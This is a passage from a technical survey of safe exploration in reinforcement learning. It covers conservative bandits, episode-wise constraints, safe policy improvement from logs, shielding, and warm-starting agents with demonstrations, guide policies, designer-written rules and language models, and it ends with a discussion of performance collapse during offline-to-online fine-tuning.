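Conservative algorithms often play the baseline for much longer than the constraint requires. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues showed this in *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) by simulating an agent that knew its exact budget. That agent had almost the same regret as an unrestricted one, so most of the conservative algorithms' extra regret came from pessimistic estimates of the budget, not from the constraint itself.

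They made two changes. Their algorithm adds up the rewards it has actually received and subtracts one safety margin from the total, instead of valuing every past action at the bottom of its range. If the most promising action is too risky, it looks for the most promising one that fits the budget before falling back on the baseline. They tested both changes on 70 random ten-action problems, with a million rounds, 40 runs per problem and α = 5%. On the problem where the improvement was smallest, the first change reduced regret by 43%, the second by 12%, and the two together by more than 51%.

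They also simulated new users of a joke recommender, using ratings from 19,181 people who had each rated the same 40 jokes. In each simulation, the agent had to learn one person's tastes, and the baseline was that person's tenth-favourite joke. Across 100 users, the new algorithm had less than half the regret of the earlier one. But each simulation ran for 100,000 rounds, far more than a real user would complete.

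The same paper considers checking the constraint only at set times, as a manager might do every few days. An agent can then explore first and make up the loss before the next check. As the checks become rarer, regret falls toward that of an unrestricted agent, but the possible harm between checks rises toward that agent's level.

All of these methods assume that the baseline's performance is known. This is reasonable if an organisation has used the baseline for years, and Wu and colleagues found that learning its value along the way barely changes their guarantee. However, an agent that estimates the baseline and a new action separately may count the same uncertainty twice. Suppose it estimates the new action at 10 ± 2 and the baseline at 9 ± 2. Based on these separate estimates, the new action could be 3 points worse. If most of the error comes from something that affects both, such as the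 weather, the new action's advantage might be 1 ± 0.5. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) estimates the difference directly and reports that the agent falls back on the baseline far less often.

Some systems learn from comparisons ("which of these two answers is better?") instead of numerical rewards. Applying an existing conservative algorithm directly to this setting can fail, with regret that grows in proportion to time. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) avoids this by having the agent keep learning from the comparisons it makes while playing the baseline. The paper leaves reinforcement learning from comparisons for future work.

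### When actions have lasting effects

In a bandit, an agent that has made a mistake can return to the baseline and immediately earn the baseline's reward, but in full reinforcement learning, the mistake may have changed the state. If a heating agent lets a building get very cold overnight, the old controller will do worse the next morning than if it had been in charge all along. Returning to the baseline may therefore not rebuild the budget.

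This makes it hard even to say what the constraint should be. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) examined four versions in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*.

| What must stay close to the baseline's total | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| The long-run average reward of each policy used | A policy may earn much less than its long-run average while the agent is using it |
| The rewards actually received | Even the best policy can fail through bad luck, and allowing for luck loosens the limit over time |
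| The expected reward over every way the learning could have gone | The agent sees only one history, so it can't estimate this |
| The expected reward of the particular policies the agent chose | The agent can check this from its data |

They adopted the last version. Their algorithm keeps a set of models of the environment that are consistent with the data. It finds the policy that does best in the most favourable model, then adds up the least reward that each past policy and the new one could earn in any of the models. If the total satisfies the constraint, it runs the new policy, and otherwise it runs the baseline.

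The algorithm's regret grows as √T over T steps, the same rate as without the constraint. However, the time it spends on the baseline can also grow as √T, while in a bandit that time stays roughly constant. The task is simpler if every episode starts from the same state, because the agent can then treat each policy much like a bandit action.

The theorem for tasks without resets assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, whatever policy it follows. Permanent damage, such as a patient's death or a burned-out compressor, violates this assumption, so the guarantee doesn't cover some of the worst accidents in critical domains. Garcelon and colleagues don't know whether conservative exploration without resets needs this assumption.

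The main test was a simulated warehouse that holds up to six items, where a manager decides each month how many to order. The baseline earned an average of 0.565 per step, against 0.603 for the best policy. The conservative agent never broke the constraint in 100 runs of 70,000 steps, with each run equal to more than 5,800 years of monthly decisions. The unrestricted agent learned faster but often broke the constraint in the first 15,000 steps, especially when α was small.

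### A limit on every episode

A cumulative budget lets an agent offset a bad episode with earlier good ones. This makes little sense for a robot that is learning to walk, because an earlier success doesn't repair the damage from a fall. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires that, with high probability, the expected reward of every episode stays above a fixed threshold.

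If the baseline earns 10 per episode and the threshold is 9, the agent can't save anything, but it can mix the baseline with a new policy. Their algorithm, StepMix, works as follows:

1. It uses the data so far to build an optimistic policy.
2. It builds a series of candidates that follow the baseline for the first few steps and then switch to the optimistic policy. The most cautious follows the baseline to the end, and the boldest never follows it.
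3. It calculates the least that each candidate might plausibly earn and finds the boldest one that still reaches the threshold.
4. It mixes this candidate with the next bolder one. The two differ at a single step, where the agent chooses between them at random.

Suppose the acceptable candidate would earn at least 9.8 and the next bolder one at least 5. The agent can then use the bolder one with probability (9.8 − 9)/(9.8 − 5), or one in six, because five-sixths of 9.8 plus one-sixth of 5 is 9. At first the estimates are so uncertain that even the baseline may not provably reach the threshold. In that case, the agent plays the baseline and collects data.

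The threshold still applies to an average over the agent's random choices. One episode in six may use the riskier policy, and anyone affected by that episode faces that policy's full risk.

The regret is of order √(SAH³K), the lowest possible without the constraint, plus terms that don't grow with the number of episodes K, apart from logarithms. One of these terms is SAH³Δ/κ², where Δ is the gap between the baseline and the best policy, and κ is how far below the baseline the threshold lies. For the task from the previous section, with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps per episode, this term is 6.4 million points if Δ = 2, κ = 1 and constants are set to 1. Halving κ raises it to 25.6 million.

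No algorithm can avoid this kind of loss entirely. A lower bound that Li and colleagues quote, which applies even to the weaker cumulative constraint, has an extra term of 2.1 million points in the same example. That equals the loss from playing the baseline for about a million episodes. An extra loss that doesn't grow with time may be negligible in theory, but making up for it could take longer than the system's lifetime.

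Li and colleagues show that an agent without an explicit baseline policy can learn one from logs. The theorem requires around five billion recorded episodes in the example, but 5,000 to 8,000 were enough for the algorithm to work well in a simulation with 5 states, 5 actions and 3 steps. In similar small tasks with a known baseline, StepMix reached the best policy without breaking the constraint in ten trials, while an unrestricted algorithm broke it early on.

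*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) also tries new policies with a limited probability and runs the baseline otherwise. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) applies an even stricter rule to every decision, requiring each action's expected reward to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. With a baseline of 10 and α = 0.1, the agent may never choose an action with an expected reward of 8, however many baseline rounds it has played. It can learn only from actions it already knows to be nearly as good as the baseline.

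### What happens with neural networks

Most of the algorithms above assume a small table of states or a simple formula for rewards. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) extended the guarantee to bandits in which a neural network predicts the cost of each action. The test tasks came from six public classification datasets, with a cost of 0.01 for choosing the right class and 1 for any other. Over 5,000 rounds, the paper's two algorithms had lower regret than an earlier conservative method that assumes linear costs. They also kept to the constraint, while versions without the safety check broke it. However, the baseline always chose the same class, which is a much lower standard than a competent operator would set.

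*Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) addresses full reinforcement learning without modelling the environment. The method estimates a new policy's reward from episodes that earlier policies generated, which works only if the policies overlap enough in the actions they take. The algorithm has a proven guarantee, but its margins of error were too wide to be practical, so the researchers capped the margin at a hand-picked value in a simulated task where a car has to climb a hill. The agent met the constraint in the tests, but the guarantee doesn't cover the capped version.

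On larger simulated tasks, they trained neural networks to estimate each policy's reward and used the disagreement between the networks to measure uncertainty. With α = 0.2, a conservative agent controlling simulated robots was safe "most of the time", but it needed a stricter limit than the intended one to be safe throughout. It also learned faster than the unrestricted agent, probably because the baseline supplied useful data. This suggests the method can reduce early losses at scale, but a hospital or factory would be relying on these experiments instead of a proof.

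### Testing a new policy on old records

A team can also train a new policy offline and keep the baseline running until there is good evidence for replacing it, an approach called safe policy improvement. The team trains the policy on part of the log, estimates its performance on the rest and deploys it only if a lower confidence bound on that estimate is high enough. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents an algorithm that can repeat this process. The user sets a minimum performance and an error rate δ, and the algorithm returns a policy below that minimum with probability at most δ. The paper tests the algorithm on a 4 × 4 grid, a simulated car on a hill and a digital marketing problem with real data.

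The usual way to estimate an untried policy's performance is to give more weight to the logged episodes that resemble those it would produce. If the old policy chose treatment Y for 10% of patients and the new one always chooses it, each Y record counts ten times. Over a sequence of decisions, the weights multiply. Only about one logged episode in a million matches the new policy at every step if the old policy chose between two actions at random at each of 20 steps and the new one always makes a particular choice. If the old policy never varied its choice in a given state, the log contains no evidence about the alternatives, so this method can't show that any of them is better.

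*The Certification Exponent* (2026) shows that any valid test needs at least log(1/δ)/K\* logged episodes on average, where δ is the allowed chance of approving a new policy that is no better than the old one. K\* measures how easily the logged data can be distinguished from data in which the new policy is no better. With δ = 5%, the minimum is about 300 episodes if K\* = 0.01 and about 3,000 if K\* = 0.001. Reducing δ to 1% raises the minimum by only about half. In the paper's test, the team starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets on each logged episode. It approves the new policy if the money reaches 1/δ, or 20 units at δ = 5%, and it can check after every episode without raising the error rate. The calculation assumes that the team knows how likely the old policy was to choose each action, which is usually true if software made the decisions but rarely if doctors did.

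The risk of error also adds up over repeated tests. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the original paper's error bound for k rounds of improvement from 2δ to kδ. At δ = 5%, the chance of at least one bad approval may be up to 50% over ten rounds, and after twenty the bound reaches 100% and guarantees nothing. The true risk may be lower, but to guarantee at most 5% overall with this bound, a team would have to test each of ten rounds at 0.5%.

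Approving or rejecting a whole policy wastes the informative parts of the log. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) changes the baseline policy only where there is enough data. Suppose that in one state the baseline chose the low setting 60% of the time, medium 30% and high 10%, and that only low and medium appear often enough in the log. The new policy keeps high at 10% and moves the other 90% to whichever of low and medium looks better. This prevents a few lucky results from misleading the agent, but the agent never learns whether high was the best setting.

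A safe policy improvement guarantee can allow the new policy to perform worse than the baseline by a set amount. *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) defines the guarantee as a probability above 1 − δ that the new policy earns at least the baseline's reward minus an allowed loss ζ. If the baseline scores 70 and ζ = 2, a score of 68 is acceptable. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that such guarantees need a substantial amount of data for each combination of state and action.

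A method can also be safe by always keeping the baseline policy. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) therefore counts both how often a method returns a policy worse than the baseline and how often it returns a better one. *SNPL* (2025) handles several requirements at once by considering only policies whose lower bounds meet every requirement, and it keeps the baseline if no policy qualifies.

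These guarantees do not protect every individual. A new treatment policy that helps 75 patients in 100, up from 70, would pass a test of average performance even if it failed ten of the 70 whom the old policy would have helped. Any flaws in the records, such as the missing variable in the earlier kidney example, also affect the test.

### Blocking individual actions

The methods so far limit the loss of reward, but some harms, such as hours in which tenants are too cold, need their own limits. Constrained Markov decision processes set such limits. Daoudi and colleagues point out that these limits also apply to the final policy, whereas conservative exploration restricts the agent only while it learns. The best permitted policy may therefore yield less reward than the best policy overall.

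Some algorithms satisfy such limits throughout learning, with high probability, if they start from a known safe policy. Li and colleagues compare two, OptPess-LP and DOPE. Both allow general costs, but their guarantees multiply the regret instead of adding a fixed amount to it. In the running example with κ = 1, the regret bound is about 900 times that of unrestricted learning for DOPE and about 9,000 times for OptPess-LP. In a simulation with 4 states, 2 actions and 3 steps, DOPE started exploring earlier than StepMix but had much higher regret, and OptPess-LP never left the baseline.

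These limits usually apply to the expected cost. A limit of five cold hours a week on average allows a policy that has none in nine weeks out of ten and 50 in the tenth. To prevent particular events, a designer can instead block the actions that lead to them. In this approach, usually called shielding, a separate program checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would break a safety rule.

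A simple shield might enforce a minimum indoor temperature of 16°C. If the boiler takes two hours to warm up, a shield that blocks only actions that would take the building below 16°C in the next hour can act too late. To leave time to recover, the shield needs a model of how fast the building cools. When the outcome is uncertain, a probabilistic shield blocks actions whose risk is above a set level. Small risks still accumulate, so a 0.1% chance of breaking the rule at each step becomes a 63% chance over 1,000 steps.

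Unlike a budget, a shield can protect the person affected by an action, but only from harms that its rule covers. A rule about temperature won't prevent damp, and a dosing limit that is safe for most patients may be too high for someone with impaired kidneys. If the rule or the model is wrong, the shield will let harmful actions through without any sign of a problem. If the rule is too strict, it may block the best action, and the agent will never collect the data that would show this.

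A designer can also start with a small set of policies known to be safe and let the agent expand it. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the agent can learn to recognise other safe policies if a continuous path of safe policies connects them to the starting set. If unsafe settings separate a better way of running a plant from the starting set, the guarantee doesn't cover it, and the agent may never reach it.

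## Simulated benchmarks: starting from demonstrations, guide policies and human knowledge

Proven guarantees rarely extend to realistic systems, so most practical work on the cold start relies on experiments. Researchers give a neural-network agent some knowledge, train it on a simulated task and compare its learning curve with that of an agent that started without it.

### How the experiments work

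Researchers usually choose tasks that others have already used. Gymnasium offers small, classic tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. In MiniGrid, an agent moves around a grid of squares and may have to find a key, unlock a door and pick up a box. ManiSkill simulates a robot arm, and Adroit simulates a robot hand. In Ant Maze, a four-legged robot walks through a maze, and the task comes with a large log of steps that other policies took.

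Many of these tasks give a reward only on success, which makes them milder versions of the keypad without a lamp. An unaided agent may score near zero for the whole experiment, so almost any useful hint looks impressive by comparison.

Results also vary by chance because the network's initial weights and the agent's exploration are random. Researchers therefore repeat each run with several random seeds, the numbers that set this randomness, and plot the average. They typically use three to 20 seeds, which can be too few. In *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning*, Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues (2023) ran a published algorithm with 20 seeds instead of the original five and got different scores, which they attributed to the number of seeds. In one maze, the algorithm averaged 33 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 33. A hospital or factory would get the result of a single run, which could be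 far from the average.

As in the older transfer studies, most learning curves also leave out the cost of the head start.

### Demonstrations

The simplest way to use demonstrations is behaviour cloning, which trains a network to predict what the demonstrator did in each state. It needs no rewards, and the agent starts out close to the demonstrator's level. But small errors take it into states that the demonstrator never visited, where it has nothing to copy. *Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an older remedy, DAgger, in which the expert says what to do in the states that the learner reaches. The paper also notes that a learner that only copies a fixed expert inherits the expert's limits.

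To do better than the expert, the agent has to learn from rewards as well. Off-policy agents store past steps in a replay buffer and train on random samples from it, so engineers can put demonstrations there before learning starts. If the keypad agent's buffer contains one correct code, the update for the last key includes a reward. Later updates pass the value back through the earlier keys, one at a time.

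In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM-Generated (Suboptimal) Demonstrations*, Kadkol and Wong (2026) had a language model write a short program to attempt each of four MiniGrid tasks. They ran the programs, kept the successful episodes and trained a Q-function on them. When online learning began, the agent took its own highest-rated action half the time, followed the program a quarter of the time and acted at random otherwise. The share of random and program actions then shrank. In tests with five seeds, an unaided agent scored near zero for most of training on the three tasks with keys and doors, while the aided agent learned much earlier.

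They then took a program that solved one task in eight sub-skills and replaced one or two of those sub-skills with random actions. Most agents trained on the damaged program started with high scores because they copied what it did well. Their scores fell to nearly zero between 500,000 and one million steps, as online updates overwrote the copied behaviour before the agents had learned to make up for the missing skill. With one damaged sub-skill, scores recovered to between 0.4 and 0.7 out of 1 after two million steps, so the drop was unlearning rather than forgetting.

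Their alternative copies the program's sense of place instead of its actions:

1. Train a network to imitate the program, using only what the agent can see.
2. Run that network for 200 episodes and record the return that followed each step, including in failed episodes.
3. Train a value estimate on these returns.
4. Give every action in a state that state's value as its initial Q-value.

The agent then has an estimate of which states are promising but no preference between actions. With one damaged sub-skill, it usually reached about 0.9 within 500,000 steps and never collapsed, but it started near zero because it had no copied behaviour to start from. The method makes learning much faster but does not remove the cold start in the first episodes.

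### A guide policy that hands over control

Giving a new agent a good policy doesn't guarantee a good start. In *Efficiently Initializing Reinforcement Learning With Prior Policies*, Uchendu and Xiao (2022) ran an experiment in a large Ant Maze. They trained a policy on offline data and used it as the actor of an actor-critic agent whose critic had random weights. Performance dropped as soon as online learning began and didn't recover.

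The cause was the critic. Training moves the actor toward the actions that the critic scores highest, and a random critic's scores have nothing to do with the maze. The first updates therefore replaced sensible actions with arbitrary ones, and the agent forgot the good policy. Uchendu and colleagues later let the pretrained policy act for 100,000 steps while training only the critic, which gave them a stronger agent to compare against. (Pretrained critics have errors too, and these can also cause a drop.)

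Their own method, Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning, leaves the good policy unchanged and uses it as a guide. A separate learner takes over part of each episode:

1. Run the guide policy alone and measure how many steps it takes on average to finish the task. Call this number h.
2. In each episode, let the guide choose the first h actions and the learner choose the rest.
3. Add the episode to the data and update the learner.
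4. Test performance at regular intervals, every 10,000 steps in the mazes. When the average over several tests has risen enough, reduce h.
5. Continue until h is zero and the learner acts alone.

If the guide policy takes 200 steps and the designer chooses ten stages, the learner takes over 20 more steps at each stage. The learner masters the end of the task first, then the part before it.

The keypad example shows why this helps. Suppose a guide presses the correct key 90% of the time. At first the guide presses 19 of the 20 keys and the learner presses the last. The guide gets all 19 right in 13.5% of attempts, and the learner then has a one-in-four chance, so the first success takes about 30 attempts on average. The handover then moves back one key at a time, and later stages are quicker because the guide has fewer keys to get right. If the learner explores only on the first key after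 the handover, all 20 stages take about 260 attempts on average, compared with 1.1 trillion for random play. The learner ends up knowing the whole code, which the guide alone enters correctly in only 12% of attempts.

Uchendu and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the guide visits the states that the best policy visits, the data an ε-greedy agent needs grows only polynomially with the length of the task, rather than exponentially as it does on the keypad without a guide. The guide doesn't have to choose good actions in those states. The error bound is proportional to C, the largest ratio of how often the best policy reaches a state to how often the guide does. In the keypad example, C is about 7.4. Optimistic algorithms also avoid exponential growth, but they need uncertainty estimates, which are hard to get from neural networks.

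The maze experiments used implicit Q-learning (IQL) to train the guide policy. IQL trains on offline data without estimating the value of actions missing from the data. The comparison agent used IQL for both pretraining and online learning. The table gives scores out of 100 after one million online steps, averaged over six mazes with 20 seeds each.

| Recorded steps for pretraining | IQL alone | Jump-Start, h shrinks in stages | Jump-Start, h random in each episode |
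|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 30 | 17 |
| 100,000 | 27 | 69 | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 78 | 84 | 78 |

The guide helped most with a moderate amount of data. With very little data, the guide itself was poor, and with a million steps, ordinary pretraining worked nearly as well. Choosing h at random also worked fairly well, which suggests that the benefit comes more from starting in good states than from the order of the stages.

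Jump-Start needed few demonstrations on a simulated grasping task, tested with three seeds. With 20, it picked up an object in 91% of attempts, compared with 19% for behaviour cloning and 0% for an agent that had the demonstrations in its replay buffer. With 200, that agent also reached 92%. On a task where a simulated hand opens a door, with 100,000 recorded steps, Jump-Start scored lower than IQL alone (29 against 50).

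The learners in these results started from scratch. When Uchendu and colleagues copied the guide's networks into the learner instead, the score in one medium-sized maze with 100,000 recorded steps fell from 82 to 16, about the same as IQL alone. Copying worked better only when the dataset was large and good.

The handover limits early losses because the guide controls most of each episode at first. But the untrained learner always finishes the episode, and in many critical domains the end is the dangerous part. On an aircraft, for example, the learner would have to land. Uchendu and colleagues also warn that a bad guide can make learning slower than random exploration. A guide that stands still in a maze, for example, holds the learner back until the handover stages are complete.

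Later work has looked for better ways to decide when the guide should withdraw. Affinita and colleagues divide each episode into blocks of several steps and pick at random whether the expert or the learner controls each block. The algorithm adjusts a single number, the expert's share of the blocks, by comparing how much reward the expert and the learner earn in their blocks from similar states. It also applies a small penalty for using the expert. Without the penalty, the share would stop falling as soon as the learner matched the expert, and the learner might never act alone.

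On 34 simulated tasks, this method learned from less data than methods with and without guidance, and it withdrew weaker experts sooner. The comparison needs a lot of experience, which a single graphics processor can generate by running thousands of simulated environments at once. The share also responds only to average reward, so it can fall even if the learner occasionally does something dangerous.

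### A fixed policy with a learned correction

A designer can also keep the existing policy permanently and train a second network to make small corrections. In this approach, called residual learning, the action is

action = base action + λ × correction

The base policy never changes, and λ is usually small, around 0.1. Roboticists first used this method in 2018 and 2019 to improve hand-written controllers, and now apply it to large policies trained on demonstrations.

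Learning a correction to a base policy is one of the most direct remedies for the cold start. The correction starts near zero, so the agent's first actions are almost identical to the base policy's. If boiler settings and the correction both range from −1 to 1, scaling the correction by λ = 0.1 keeps the agent within 0.1 of the base policy's setting. The same limit prevents the agent from fixing a base policy that is badly wrong.

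Residual agents still start with an untrained critic, which can push the correction in harmful directions. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?*, studied this problem on simulated robot tasks with eight seeds. They ran the base policy alone for 20,000 steps and stored the data in the replay buffer before training began. Without this data, the agent completely failed to learn the hardest of three test tasks, inserting a peg into a hole. Adding random exploration during collection gave no further benefit.

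This seems to conflict with the theoretical result that records of good behaviour barely reduce early losses. But a residual agent searches only near the base policy, so it only needs to know the value of nearby actions, which the base policy's own records cover. An organisation with an existing controller can also collect this data without extra risk, although 20,000 hourly decisions would take more than two years.

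Pretraining the critic separately on this data did not help and often made things worse. The underlying algorithm rewards varied behaviour and penalises predictable behaviour. Because the correction starts near zero, it is almost completely predictable. The penalty was therefore about ten times the size of the task reward, and the critic learned the penalty instead of the task. Removing the penalty during pretraining avoided this, but the critic was then trained on a different target from the one used later, and learning was still no faster.

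The other difficulty is that a small correction hardly changes the critic's input. Ma and colleagues applied layer normalisation, a standard technique that rescales the signals inside a network, to the critic, which made it about twice as sensitive to the correction. With both changes, agents learned about five times faster than earlier residual methods on six of the tasks. They reached 90% success at inserting the peg about six times faster than the strongest earlier method, which can need more than a million steps. The researchers leave tests on real robots to future work.

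### Transfer from other tasks

When nobody has demonstrated the task, an agent may be able to use what it learned on a similar one. Uchendu and colleagues trained a guide to pick up any object, then used it to teach a learner to pick up one particular object. The guide was worse than one trained on the exact task, but the learner still did better than without a guide. However, Wan and colleagues point out in their paper on decision theory that transfer can be harmful when the tasks match poorly.

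Since then, developers have trained large robot models on many tasks at once. These vision-language-action models take a camera image and an instruction, such as "pick up the cube", and produce a movement. Because they tend to be slow and imprecise, *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues, 2026) uses one only to guide early training. The method queries the model on at most 20% of steps and rewards the learner for moving in a similar direction to the model's suggestion, but lets it choose how far to move. The guidance stops permanently once the learner's reward has clearly started to improve.

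The tests covered nine versions of simulated arm tasks, with deliberately poor reward signals and six seeds. The adviser alone succeeded in about 40% of attempts. After a fixed amount of training, the method's average success rate was 78%, compared with 34% for an unaided agent and 35% for one that had to match the adviser's movements exactly. The method came first on seven of the nine versions. On one of the others, it succeeded 39% of the time, while the agent that matched movements exactly reached 87%. Some results varied widely between seeds, and on one task the average was 66% with a confidence interval from 0% to 100%.

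Even weak advisers helped, including two that succeeded only 10% of the time. But the robot model often needs extensive extra training on the new environment before its advice is useful. Because the learner chooses every action itself, the adviser shortens the cold start but doesn't prevent bad actions on the first day.

### A rule written by a designer

Human knowledge can also take the form of a rule. *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (2025) distinguishes methods by what the advice changes, which can be the agent's preferences between actions, its rewards, its final choice of action or the policy it explores with.

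Wan and colleagues, whose paper addresses the cold start directly, put the advice into the agent's output. They call their method decision theory-guided because it begins with a utility function, a formula that scores each action. In the pole-balancing task, a cart can move left or right, and an episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees (0.209 radians), the cart goes too far or 100 steps have passed. Each step earns 1 point. The utility function is

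U(push right) = angle / 0.209
U(push left) = −angle / 0.209

where a positive angle means that the pole is leaning right. If the pole leans 6 degrees to the right, pushing right scores 0.5 and pushing left −0.5. The formula uses only one of the four variables that the agent observes. It ignores the cart's position and how fast the cart and pole are moving.

The method combines this rule with a neural network in five steps:

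1. Convert the utilities into probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how strongly the rule favours the better action.
2. Turn these probabilities back into scores on the same scale as the network's output.
3. Add them to the network's scores after multiplying them by a weight w.
4. Convert the total into the probabilities from which the agent chooses its action.
5. Train the network with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, and lower w from 1 to 0 as training proceeds.

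The network's scores start near zero, so the agent initially behaves like the rule. With a temperature of 1 and the pole at 6 degrees, it pushes right 73% of the time. If the network hasn't learned anything by the time the rule's weight w reaches 0.5, this falls to 62%, and at w = 0 the agent chooses at random. The weight falls on a fixed schedule, whether or not the network is ready to replace the rule. Jump-Start and the method of Affinita and colleagues both withdraw the guide according to the learner's progress.

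The other test was a series of mazes from 3 × 3 to 8 × 8 squares. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the exit and lost a little for every step. Here the utility of a move was 1 divided by the straight-line distance from the new square to the exit, or 0 if a wall blocked the move. This rule can lead the agent into a dead end, because the route out may first go away from the exit. On its own, the rule gave unsteady results in mazes of 7 × 7 and larger.

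Each result was averaged over 100 runs of 500 episodes. The comparison agents were the rule alone, an unaided learner and a learner that reused its experience more often. The maze comparisons also included a learner that had practised for 100 episodes in a 3 × 3 maze, and the pole task comparison included one that had first imitated an expert for 300 episodes.

In the pole task, the guided agent started higher than the other learners and improved faster, but they all ended at similar levels. In the mazes, the guided agent did best at every size, and its lead over the unaided agent grew as the mazes got larger. Overall, Wan and colleagues report up to 184% more reward than the unaided learner early in training and up to 53% more at the end in large mazes. The guided agent took longer to compute each step.

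These percentages are best cases, and the baseline was low. For example, a rise from 0.25 to 0.71 points is a 184% increase. Wan and colleagues present the method as safer and faster, but they measured only reward and computing time. To support a safety claim, they would need to count harmful events, such as the pole falling during the first 20 episodes.

### Knowledge from a language model

If no expert or suitable rule is available, a language model may be able to supply the initial knowledge. In *Improving the Data-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning by Warm-starting with LLM*, Duong, Yang and Zhang (2025) had a seven-billion-parameter model play the first ten episodes of six small Gymnasium tasks. They trained an agent on these episodes for 1,000 steps, then discarded the episodes and continued with ordinary online learning. Over five seeds, the agent collected up to four times as much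 reward as one trained from scratch.

The language model often played badly, but its episodes were more useful than those of a random agent or an agent just starting to learn. A larger model gave no clear advantage. Training on the ten episodes first worked better than mixing them with the agent's new experience, perhaps because so few episodes have little influence once the agent's own data outnumbers them. In the pole task, one of the easiest, the method sometimes did worse than learning from scratch.

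In Kadkol and Wong's experiments, Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 generated the program. In *Can Jev be Your Q or Policy in Reinforcement Learning?*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a model that picks from a list of options instead of writing text. In one of their methods, the model chooses the exploratory actions that an ε-greedy agent would otherwise take at random. Across nine MiniGrid tasks and three Atari games, agents that used the model did better than a standard learner, including on tasks where the standard learner made no progress. The model can't replace the critic, however, because it only ranks actions, and Q-learning needs values on the same scale as the rewards.

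These are games and puzzles that probably appear in language models' training data. *Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025), a case study, tried the idea in a critical domain, using language models to generate imaginary user responses for a digital health app that encourages behaviour change. The generated responses were useful when no real data existed, but once there were 40 to 200 real responses per action, the real data was clearly better than any number of generated responses. Small changes in prompt wording also changed the results.

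An app that chooses between five kinds of message would need 200 to 1,000 real responses to reach that point. With 100 users who each get one message a day, this would take two to ten days. In such an app, a language model can improve the first week, when early mistakes might make people leave, but it can't replace collecting data.

### How far the results carry

These methods often do best on very small tasks. An 8 × 8 maze has 64 squares and four actions, so a table of 256 numbers can hold its entire Q-function. Someone who writes a rule for balancing a pole already knows most of the solution, but writing an equally good rule for treating a patient would require the medical knowledge that the agent is supposed to discover.

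Jump-Start performed poorly on harder simulated tasks. In the largest Ant Mazes, with 10,000 recorded steps, it scored 0.1 out of 100. Where it succeeded, it still needed a million online steps, which would take 114 years for a controller that acts once an hour.

Tuning is a less obvious obstacle, because in an occupied building each trial would be another cold start. To choose the number of stages for Jump-Start, Uchendu and colleagues started with a high number and reduced it until the learner began to fail. In one maze they also varied two settings that control when the guide hands steps over to the learner. The final scores ranged from 47 to 80, though each came from a single run. Kadkol and Wong ran each program that the language model wrote, watched it fail and asked for corrections, repeating this about six times for the hardest task.

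## Simulated benchmarks: why pretrained agents get worse when online learning begins

In Uchendu and Xiao's maze experiment, an untrained critic ruined a good pretrained policy. Agents whose critic is also pretrained start with sensible Q-values, but they often still get worse when online learning begins, and some never recover. In a building or a hospital, the warm start would then only postpone the early period of poor performance.

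Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2024) distinguish unlearning from forgetting in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data*. Unlearning is a fall in performance at the start of online learning, from which the agent may recover. Forgetting is damage so severe that further online training hardly repairs it. An operator can't tell which is happening while the score is dropping.

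In the simulated task kitchen-partial, a robot arm has to do four kitchen jobs in sequence. In one experiment, agents pretrained on this task with three offline algorithms then learned online without the offline data. Agents that used conservative Q-learning (CQL) or implicit Q-learning (IQL) fell to a success rate of nearly 0% and stayed there. An agent that used Cal-QL, a version of CQL designed for online learning, fell and recovered, but hardly improved on its pretrained level. When the agents also kept training on the offline data, all three algorithms worked as intended.

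### How low values spread

The trouble starts with a precaution. An agent that learns from fixed records can't try an action to check its value. If its network overrates an action that the records don't contain, no later experience corrects the error, and the policy moves toward that action. CQL guards against this with an extra term in the quantity that training minimises:

loss = α × (average Q of the policy's actions − average Q of the recorded actions) + ordinary Q-learning error

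The extra term lowers the values of actions the policy proposes and raises the values of actions in the records. These changes roughly cancel for actions in both groups, so mainly unfamiliar actions end up with low values. The setting α controls the strength of the effect.

This pessimism is useful while the agent can't act, but it can do damage afterwards. Suppose that every step pays 1 and γ = 0.9, so a good action that the agent can repeat forever is worth 10. After pretraining, the Q-function gives this action 8, a mediocre recorded action 4 and unfamiliar actions 2. Online learning can then go wrong as follows:

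1. The agent takes the good action and reaches a state slightly different from any in the records.
2. Whatever the policy does next is unfamiliar there, so the Q-function gives it a value of 2.
3. The update for the good action uses that number. Its target is 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, so its value falls from 8 toward 2.8.
4. The action before it now has a target of 1 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3.5, where it would have had 8.2. The low value spreads backward from step to step.
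5. If the agent is still using CQL's penalty, the values of unfamiliar actions keep falling. When they reach 1, the target in step 3 is only 1.9.
6. The mediocre action still has a value of 4, so the policy switches to it.

Zhou and colleagues call this process a downward spiral. In their experiments, the Q-values eventually recovered, but by then the policy had lost what it learned in pretraining.

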